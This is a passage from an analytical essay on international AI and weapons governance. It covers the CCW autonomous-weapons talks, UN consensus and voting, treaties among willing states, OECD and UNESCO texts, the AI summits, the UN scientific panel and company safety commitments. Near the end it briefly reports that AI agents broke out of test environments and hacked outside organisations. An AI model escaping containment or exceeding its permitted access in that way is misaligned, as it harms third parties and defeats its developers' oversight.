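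On 29 October the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But the Assembly could only recommend negotiations. The convention's members had to launch them, and any opponent that belonged to the convention could refuse.

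In 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers, so members held their meeting informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors such talks. The members' review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with another dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News reports in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia's objections again forced the cancellation of some formal sessions that year, and delegations did much of the drafting behind closed doors.

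Around 100 countries supported binding rules. In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, there is a step-by-step account of how the text changed:

| Time | What the draft asked members to do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", both in brackets; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
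| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

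By two in the morning, the majority had already given up its main demand, a commitment to a binding text. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text within 90 minutes. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind.

Løvold is the only source for the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions", and his publication belongs to Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed the change of verb, saying some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He also expected the coming talks to establish which weapons the law forbids and which it regulates, so members can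 still discuss prohibitions without the phrase. The final decision leaves the expert group to make a recommendation on legal force, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a Japanese news site. Since that group also works by consensus, Russia and the United States can block a binding text again in 2028.

Supporters of the outcome could point to some progress. The Swiss government called it a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The verb in 2021 was also "elaborate", but its object was "possible measures" and is now "an instrument". This is a small advance on the previous mandate, and it looks like a defeat only when compared with what most members wanted. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged both readings when she spoke of a glass half full or half empty, in ABC News' *Nations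 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In the same story, the campaigner and physicist Max Tegmark complained that states were settling for talk "for the 14th year".

### The case against a binding mandate

Among the resisting governments, Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that the convention is the right forum because the main military powers belong to it. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) described the aim of an Assembly resolution on the subject as "unacceptable". The United States argued in a 2018 working paper that autonomy could spare civilians, for example by making weapons more accurate or letting them abort an attack. Both governments prefer voluntary guidelines, and none of the resisting governments says that autonomous weapons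 should be free of law.

Their best practical argument is that compliance would be hard to verify. A software update can turn a drone that needs a pilot's approval into one that doesn't, and an inspector would see no difference. A government that required such approval could not be sure its rivals did too. This is a reason to doubt that a treaty would work, but it also applies to voluntary guidelines and does not explain why other states should not negotiate a treaty.

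The veto is harder to defend because a protocol binds only the members that accept it, and a country can join the convention by accepting as few as two protocols. Russia could have let the others negotiate and then declined to accept the result. It probably resisted because a protocol could affect it anyway, by making the weapons less acceptable and giving critics a standard to cite. If so, Russia thinks international texts have more influence than the sceptics do.

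*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Reuters, 2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the convention. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. A treaty among those 130 countries is therefore possible, but the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers.

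### How often the General Assembly votes

The Assembly can vote, unlike the convention's members, but it seldom does. About 80 per cent of its resolutions pass by consensus, according to the UN's guide for student Model UN conferences. That share has sometimes been lower. *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations* (Häge and Hug, 2016) shows that it has changed considerably over the decades, and that researchers who look only at votes get a misleading picture of how far governments disagree.

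Votes have become more common since early 2025, when the United States began to oppose texts it had previously let pass. In March 2025 it cast the only vote against an International Day of Hope. The change is clearest in the Second Committee, where recorded votes had become routine by late 2025, a year before the committee split over AI governance.

One government can force a vote on a resolution that all the others accept, so the share of resolutions adopted by consensus can fall without wider disagreement among states. If the Assembly considers 300 resolutions in a year and one state demands votes on 30 that would otherwise have passed by consensus, the share falls by 10 percentage points even though the other 192 members have not changed their positions. A resolution that passes by 168 to 4 may also have firmer support than a consensus text that a dozen governments have dissociated themselves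 from.

### Three texts adopted by vote

If consensus were the main obstacle, texts adopted by vote should change conduct more. Three Assembly resolutions on technology allow a rough test:

| Text | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles on satellite television, 1982 | 107 | 13 | 13 | United States, United Kingdom, West Germany, Japan |
| Declaration on human cloning, 2005 | 84 | 34 | 37 | United Kingdom, China, India, Japan |
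| Resolution on anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | 155 | 9 | 9 | Russia, China, Iran |

The first concerned satellites that broadcast directly to homes in other countries. Many developing and communist governments feared foreign propaganda and advertising. Under the principles, a state planning such a service should notify and consult the receiving countries, and begin only after reaching an agreement with them. Western governments objected that this would let any government censor what its citizens watched.

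The rule's opponents ignored it. In the early 1990s Star TV, a company based in Hong Kong, began broadcasting across much of Asia without waiting for such agreements. China and Iran, which disliked foreign channels, restricted satellite dishes at home instead. COPUOS, the UN's space committee, had worked by consensus until the dispute over television, and it returned to consensus afterwards. The Assembly adopted without a vote the committee's next two sets of principles, on observing the Earth from space and on nuclear power sources.

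The cloning declaration is worse evidence for the critics of consensus, because the dispute behind it prevented a treaty that almost everyone would have accepted. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a baby and which hardly any government defended. But the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain, China and several other countries allowed. In November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the subject. The declaration the Assembly finally adopted called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", a phrase each government could interpret for itself.

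Britain said the declaration would not affect its research, and scientists in Newcastle announced a cloned human embryo within months. Australia and the United States voted in favour, but Australia legalised research cloning in 2006 and Congress never passed a federal ban. No one has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child, but the declaration may not be the reason, because many countries had banned reproductive cloning before 2005 and the technique remains dangerous for mother and child.

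The 2022 resolution on missile tests, adopted by a vote, is clearer than the debris guidelines, which make an exception for "necessary" destruction. It calls on all states to commit not to test missiles that destroy satellites, at any altitude. Of the four countries that have carried out such tests, the United States sponsored the resolution, having announced its own commitment that April, Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. Russia and China objected that it would stop tests without restricting the weapons themselves, and said they wanted a treaty on weapons in space.

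More than 30 governments have committed not to destroy satellites in missile tests, though most of them have never had a missile that could reach one. In the three years after Russia's test of November 2021, no country is known to have destroyed another satellite with a missile. This is weak evidence that the resolution had an effect, because such tests were already rare, with more than ten years between some of them, and each of the four countries that had carried them out had already shown it could destroy a satellite.

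### Treaties without the holdouts

Governments can also leave a consensus forum and make a treaty among themselves. They have done this twice for weapons that the conventional weapons convention failed to ban. Both treaties have demanding terms, and the largest military powers did not join either.

In May 1996 the convention's members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of several years, but the others refused. In December 122 governments signed the treaty, and the United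 States did not.

Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. The research network Landmine Monitor recorded over 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and around 3,300 in 2013. By 2024 the number was back above 6,000, largely because of new wars and homemade mines used by armed groups, which had no part in the treaty. Earlier clearance and the end of several civil wars would have reduced casualties somewhat even without a ban.

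The treaty may also have influenced countries outside it. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the ban changed what even non-members consider acceptable. But the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the talks began, and sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, which never joined, has used them in Ukraine on a very large scale.

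Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many don't explode until someone picks them up. When the convention's members declined to negotiate a ban in November 2006, Norway started separate talks. In May 2008, 107 governments adopted a treaty in Dublin. Its members have now destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained about 179 million small bombs. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine did not join. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine.

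The United States then went back to the consensus forum with a weaker proposal. The 2011 draft would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980 and regulated the rest. About 50 countries, most of them committed to the stricter treaty, rejected it because they feared it would make the newer weapons look legitimate. Here the veto protected the stricter treaty, although the draft might have removed many old munitions from countries that would never join that treaty.

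Treaties among willing states can also lose members. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland and Poland early in 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus and said they might need mines to slow an invasion. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, though the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country leave during a war.

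Few countries left the landmine treaty, and about 160 remain, but those that left were the members for whom the ban had become the heaviest burden. The European members had given up mines for 20 years while expecting no invasion, so the treaty had demanded less of them than it appeared to. Its binding form still made a difference, because each departing government had to ask its parliament, give six months' notice and defend the decision in public, whereas a state can drop a voluntary norm without telling anyone.

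### What research finds about breadth and depth

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), the American political scientist Michael Gilligan used a mathematical model to show that governments have to choose between a weak text for everyone and a strong one for a few only if every member must adopt the same policy. Critics of consensus assume that they always face this choice. Admitting a reluctant country does pull down a common standard, but if members may take on different obligations, that country can promise a little and the others need not promise any less.

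In a hypothetical example, five countries sharing a river could agree on a uniform cut in waste of only 5 per cent. If each had instead promised the largest cut it would accept, the average would have been 29 per cent, assuming equal discharges. The Montreal Protocol also varied its requirements by country, giving developing countries ten extra years to reduce CFCs.

Letting countries take on different obligations works less well where one country's willingness depends on what another does. A shipping company may oppose a national rule that its foreign competitors escape. A general will be reluctant to give up a weapon that the army across the border keeps, as the withdrawals from the landmine treaty show. It also requires the more willing countries to tolerate others that contribute little.

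Thomas Bernauer and three colleagues tested the trade-off on real agreements in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). They argued that depth has several parts, which may affect membership in different ways, and collected data on more than 200 global environmental treaties. The results only partly fit the usual assumption:

| Feature of the treaty | Association with participation |
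|---|---|
| More specific obligations | Fewer countries join |
| Monitoring and enforcement | No clear reduction |
| Ways of settling disputes | More countries tend to join |
| Assistance for members | Substantially more countries join |

Bernauer and his colleagues conclude that negotiators do not necessarily need to weaken a treaty to attract members. This undercuts the sceptics' claim that broader participation always means shallower commitments, and it suggests that delegations concede too much when they drop monitoring to keep every country in. However, the data include only concluded treaties, so they would miss any intrusive proposals that states killed during negotiations, as the United States did with the biological weapons protocol in 2001. The enforcement clauses in many environmental treaties are also mild. And counting members gives every country equal weight, although a treaty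 on satellites needs the countries that launch them.

How much it matters that some countries refuse a rule depends on how much of the harm they cause. Suppose ships from ten countries lose 1,000 containers overboard each year. A weak rule that all ten accept would cut each country's losses by 10 per cent, preventing the loss of 100 containers. A strong rule would cut losses by 50 per cent, but only for the seven countries that accept it. If each of the ten countries loses 100 containers, the strong rule would prevent 350 losses. If the three that refuse it lose 900 between them, it would prevent only 50.

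| Containers saved each year | Harm spread evenly | Harm concentrated in the holdouts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak rule for all ten | 100 | 100 |
| Strong rule for seven | 350 | 50 |
| Strong rule for seven, weak rule for the other three | 380 | 140 |

With these figures, the strong rule saves more containers if its members account for more than a fifth of the losses. Landmines came closer to the even case, because dozens of countries had laid, stored or sold them. Anti-satellite missiles and nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined.

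Even in the concentrated case, the weak rule saves more than the strong rule for seven only if the holdouts make at least about 44 per cent of the cuts they promised. The strong rule would also match the weak one if its members' example or criticism led the holdouts to reduce their losses by about 6 per cent without joining. Bower attributes this kind of outside influence to the landmine ban.

The combination in the last row does best in both cases, and the conventional weapons convention would permit it, since members can accept some protocols and refuse others. But the three holdouts would have to let the other seven go ahead, which Russia would not do in Geneva. The seven would also have to accept a weak rule alongside their own, which supporters of the cluster munitions treaty refused to do in 2011.

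## What UN resolutions and summit declarations on AI have changed

At the UN, governments have looked for wording on AI that every country could accept, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the first AI summits started with smaller groups. The oldest of the resulting texts dates from 2019. That is long enough to judge whether a shared definition has spread, but too short to judge most effects on statutes, standards or treaties.

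### The OECD's definition

In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries accepted five principles for trustworthy AI, including transparency, safety and accountability, along with five recommendations to governments. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. The principles were so general that few governments had to change anything.

The OECD's definition of AI had more influence than its principles. It described an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. When the European Commission proposed an AI law in April 2021, it borrowed the OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives" but added a list of programming techniques that included ordinary statistics. Critics complained that under the Commission's definition, a simple sales forecast could count as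 AI.

EU legislators later dropped the list. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition to cover systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and the EU AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same words. The definition excludes a thermostat that turns on the heating at 18 degrees, because it follows a rule that somebody wrote, but probably covers a program that works out from past weather and fuel bills when to heat a house.

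The OECD also borrowed from the Commission, whose 2021 draft listed "content" among the things an AI system can produce. The OECD added it in 2023. The Council of Europe's AI treaty and a 2024 Colorado law also use close variants of the OECD definition. But most of the governments behind these rules had helped write the OECD principles or had accepted them from the start, so the rules are not good evidence that outsiders find the definition persuasive.

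The EU would have regulated AI without the OECD. The OECD's definition of AI helps determine which systems the EU law covers, but not what their makers must do. In practice, it lets a company selling in Europe and Colorado use much the same test for what counts as AI in both places. This effect on national rules is modest, but it is easier to document than any other effect of an international text on AI.

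### UNESCO's assessments

UNESCO's 193 members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The United States was not a member then. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

UNESCO's recommendation is more demanding than the OECD principles, because it opposes using AI for social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour) and mass surveillance. China accepted it without dismantling its surveillance systems. The EU banned social scoring in the AI Act, but the Commission had proposed that ban seven months before UNESCO adopted the recommendation.

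UNESCO has had more effect through its readiness assessments, in which officials and local experts answer a long questionnaire about a country's laws, skills, data and infrastructure. Dozens of countries have started one. Chile was the first to finish, and in 2024 its government published a revised national AI policy and sent an AI bill to its congress. The assessment contributed to both, but Chile had already adopted an AI policy in 2021, and the bill also follows the EU's approach of regulating AI by level of risk. As with the reports on biological research, the assessments are probably most useful to governments that want to act but lack the staff.

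### Four summits

The British government invited a small group of countries to Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the most capable AI models. Later hosts invited more governments and widened the subject:

| Summit | Who accepted the main text | Who did not | Content on severe risks | Institutions that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia did not attend | Warned of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models | British and American safety institutes; an international scientific report |
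| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | Ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks | An international network of safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom | General wording on safe and trustworthy AI | A foundation for AI in the public interest |
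| New Delhi, February 2026 | Close to 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | No leading AI power | Little; mostly access, skills and economic benefits | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and research |

The ministers at the Seoul summit went furthest on safety. They wanted to identify the thresholds at which a model's abilities would be too dangerous without additional safeguards, for example if it could evade human oversight or help someone make a chemical weapon. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. Governments have never agreed on the thresholds, but 16 AI companies made written promises on the subject at the summit.

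After the Seoul summit, more governments endorsed the summit declarations, which contained less about safety. Underdal's law predicts this, but the hosts also had their own priorities. France wanted investment, and India wanted AI to benefit developing countries. The American government changed three weeks before the Paris summit, where Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation.

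Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because the text did too little, which does not fit the law at all. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States, by contrast, objected to international rules in general.

The safety institutes are the summits' most important result. They test advanced models, often before release, and some have found weaknesses that companies then fixed. But Britain had set up a taskforce for this work months before Bletchley, and President Biden signed an order on AI safety two days before the summit opened. Bletchley probably brought the announcements forward and encouraged Japan, Singapore and others to set up their own institutes. The British and American institutes survived the change of political mood but were renamed in 2025, as the AI Security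 Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation respectively.

The scientific report has also continued, with its first two full editions published in January 2025 and February 2026. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and about 30 governments have nominated advisers. It gave governments a shared account of the evidence on AI risks before the UN had its own panel.

### The Assembly resolutions of 2024

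The United States led the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, in March 2024, and 123 countries co-sponsored it, including China, according to the Morning Star. The resolution encouraged governments to test AI systems for risks before deployment. It also called on them to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it created no body to follow up on either point.

The resolution's main theme, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, came almost word for word from the title of the executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ten months after the resolution's adoption. The resolution did not prevent its own sponsor from abandoning the policy it was based on.

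The paragraph on human rights has no well-known effect on conduct either. Courts have stopped some government AI systems, but they relied on binding law. In 2020, for example, a Dutch court halted a welfare fraud detection program because it violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

China's resolution of July 2024 called for help for developing countries and dealt less with risk. China then ran training workshops, and that December it and Zambia set up a group of countries at the UN to promote such help. China would probably have run the workshops anyway to gain influence in Africa and Asia, but the resolution gave them a UN mandate.

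In September 2024, governments agreed to create new institutions when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Russia tried at the last moment to add a paragraph against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs. The UN General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the package without a vote. The possibility of a vote protected the consensus here because Russia could see that it would lose.

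### What the panel and the dialogue may do

In the Compact, governments decided to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but left the terms to negotiations that began in January 2025. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, an early draft included a "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary of the Assembly that would have met twice a year, discussed the panel's work and elected members of an appointments committee. The final resolution does not include this body.

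By June the negotiators had cut detail on both institutions (CADE, *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*). They then explicitly excluded military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. In a letter of 17 July, the facilitators, Costa Rica's ambassador Chan Valverde (2025) and her Spanish colleague, gave delegations until 1 p.m. the next day to object to the fourth revision.

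The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August. The terms in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) are narrow:

| | Scientific panel | Global dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving three years in a personal capacity | All governments, with companies, researchers and campaign groups |
| How often | One report a year, plus short thematic briefs | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
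| What it produces | A summary of existing research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | A summary written by the two co-chairs |
| Link to governments | Up to two discussions a year with the Assembly | The second dialogue's co-chairs consult governments on "common understandings" |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | The same |

The panel has no authority to test models, inspect companies or recommend particular rules. At most two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The dialogue has no mandate to adopt rules. The Assembly also requested this new work without providing extra UN money for it, as it does in a growing share of its resolutions.

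The arrangement may also be temporary. The Assembly can reconsider both institutions when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, although the panel members' terms run until February 2029.

### The vote on the panel's members

Consensus on the panel lasted less than six months. The Secretary-General's office chose 40 of more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. When the list reached the Assembly in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

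The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

The United States could have objected the previous August, at the meeting that created the panel. There it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It let the AI resolution pass without a vote. The European Union's speaker that day welcomed the consensus as "a strong signal to the world", but the consensus did not show that the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, supported the panel.

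The United States voted against the appointments but did not stop them. Once the Assembly had created the panel, opponents needed a majority to block its members but had only two votes.

### The first report and the Geneva dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth in AI's capabilities. Its summary also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they regulate but may not get clear evidence until it is too late. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to the economy, security, human rights and child safety.

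Much of this overlaps with the report that came out of the Bletchley summit, and Bengio is prominent in both. But the UN panel's members come from every region and the whole Assembly appointed them, so governments outside the original summit group have less reason to dismiss its findings as the view of rich countries. The panel published its summary in all six official UN languages, though the full report is available only in English and French.

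Delegations had only five days to read it before the dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, over 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. By either count, several times as many governments attended as had gone to Bletchley.

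The dialogue's written result is a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They listed subjects on which views seemed to be converging, such as unequal access to AI, the protection of children and human rights, and the need for more cooperation. No government had to negotiate or approve the summary, so it commits none of them.

Analysts soon asked what the forum was for. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published in September by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, notes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. Two months later, in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the centre urged the new co-chairs to plan the next meeting around the panel's findings. The panel's first annual report is due before that meeting, which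 will be held in New York in May 2027.

The August 2025 resolution created both bodies, but it is too early to expect an effect on national rules. The first sign would be a government citing the panel when it writes or defends a regulation, and the evidence would be stronger if that government had no safety institute of its own. The resolution does not require governments to report anything, so progress in reporting would need a new decision.

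### The split in November 2026

Russia introduced its draft on AI governance in the Second Committee that autumn, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The draft's 13 paragraphs would review the first year of the panel and the dialogue and express governments' support for both. They would also affirm the UN's central role in coordinating discussion of AI and call for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own data and systems. According to Kommersant, the draft includes a commitment to protect human rights throughout an AI system's life.

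The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes takes its figure of 47 abstentions from a UN press release, while the figure of 42 appears in reports that rely on Russia's delegation. The UN's figure is safer, although its press releases are not official records. If 47 countries abstained, 104 either opposed the draft or abstained, 25 more than voted for it.

Each side explained the split differently:

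| Who | Vote | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | For | The UN should confirm its support for the new bodies and help developing countries |
| Cuba | For | Developing countries need a real part in making AI and setting its rules |
| Mexico | For | Supported the text, but wanted the existing mandates of the panel and dialogue respected |
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
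| European Union | Against | The draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process in advance |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedure |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secure funding for poorer countries to take part in the second dialogue |

Russia had made concessions. According to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told the committee that negotiators had dealt with complaints about parallel talks, selective quotation from the Geneva summary and too much attention to open-source technology. He denied that Russia had wanted to break the consensus and said some opponents did not want the text to mention help for developing countries or the concentration of technology in a few companies and states.

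The procedural objection has some merit. In August 2025 the Assembly asked the co-chairs of the second dialogue to find "common understandings", and their conclusions are meant to inform the review of the Compact. A Russian text that drew its own lessons from the first dialogue could pre-empt both. But procedure was probably also a convenient reason for governments that did not want to support a Russian text, co-sponsored by North Korea, during the war in Ukraine.

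Fifty-seven countries opposed the text on AI, while only three opposed the text on trade and three the text on sand and dust storms. The size of the opposition matters more than the fact that the vote was recorded, since the committee held recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved at that meeting.

States had divided over AI before. In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one the year before, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American diplomats said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime", and Russia also opposed it. That autumn the Assembly's First Committee passed a draft on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 118 to 9, according to the United Nations. The November 2026 vote was new because it was on a general text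 about civilian AI, a subject on which the Assembly had adopted its earlier resolutions without a vote.

The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. Adopting it would make little practical difference, because the panel and the dialogue already have their mandates. The recent vote may do more harm to the second dialogue, because its co-chairs now have to find common ground among governments that voted against one another on the same subject.

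### The Secretary-General's deadline

On 23 November, the same week as the vote, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. He was speaking at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

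The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be accountable in the same way as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. He also proposed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These proposals would require much more of governments than any of the Assembly's AI resolutions, and would resume the work on thresholds that ministers left unfinished in Seoul.

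The Bridgetown summit shows how far governments are from that. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged an international effort to keep the most advanced models under human control. Yet the summit's formal call to action, as Xinhua describes it, was for more investment in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of the processors that AI systems run on. For governments whose researchers can't afford to run large models, gaining that capacity is a more immediate concern than testing standards for companies in California or Hangzhou.

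A secretary-general cannot force governments to negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor will have two obvious opportunities before the deadline, the New York dialogue in May 2027 and the September 2027 opening of the Assembly session that will review the Compact. The dialogue's present mandate covers only "common understandings", so member states would first have to decide to negotiate a framework.

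## What the record implies for AI safety commitments

While governments negotiated over wording at the UN, AI companies made their own safety promises. Researchers have since graded two sets of these promises, from 2023 and 2024.

Most of the earlier texts dealt with ships, satellites and laboratories that governments owned or licensed. The most capable AI systems, called frontier models, belong to a handful of private companies, most of them American. A government can promise little about these models without first persuading the companies or passing a law. The small number of companies may help, though, because the driftnet ban and the other texts that preceded large changes also depended on only a few governments or companies.

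AI also changes faster than earlier technologies. A satellite takes years to design and may work for a decade, so a debris guideline that takes five years to negotiate can still suit the satellites in use. AI developers release new models every few months, and a test that officials agree on in January may be too easy for the models available by December.

The hardest difference to overcome is that much of the relevant conduct takes place on companies' own computers. Outsiders can track a dead satellite by radar, but they cannot see whether a company ran the tests it promised. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. Both companies disclosed the breaches. If an agent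 had broken a rule without leaving the company's network, there would have been no outside victim to notice.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft, label AI-generated images and audio, and report what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

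In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 questions, while Apple satisfied only four.

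The averages for particular promises need some explanation:

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and sound | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and passed automatically |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
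| Share non-public safety information with governments | 13% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |

The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, because a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. For most of the promises, the companies had never agreed to publish any, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it guards its models.

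It is even harder to tell what the promises changed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have advertised anyway. The first seven signatories scored an average of 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing practices better. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, partly to show what they did differently because of it.

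### The Seoul frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, are more exact. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

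Eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Of the 12 companies that did publish, Anthropic and OpenAI had done so in 2023 and Google a few days before the summit, so the Seoul promise can have prompted at most the other nine.

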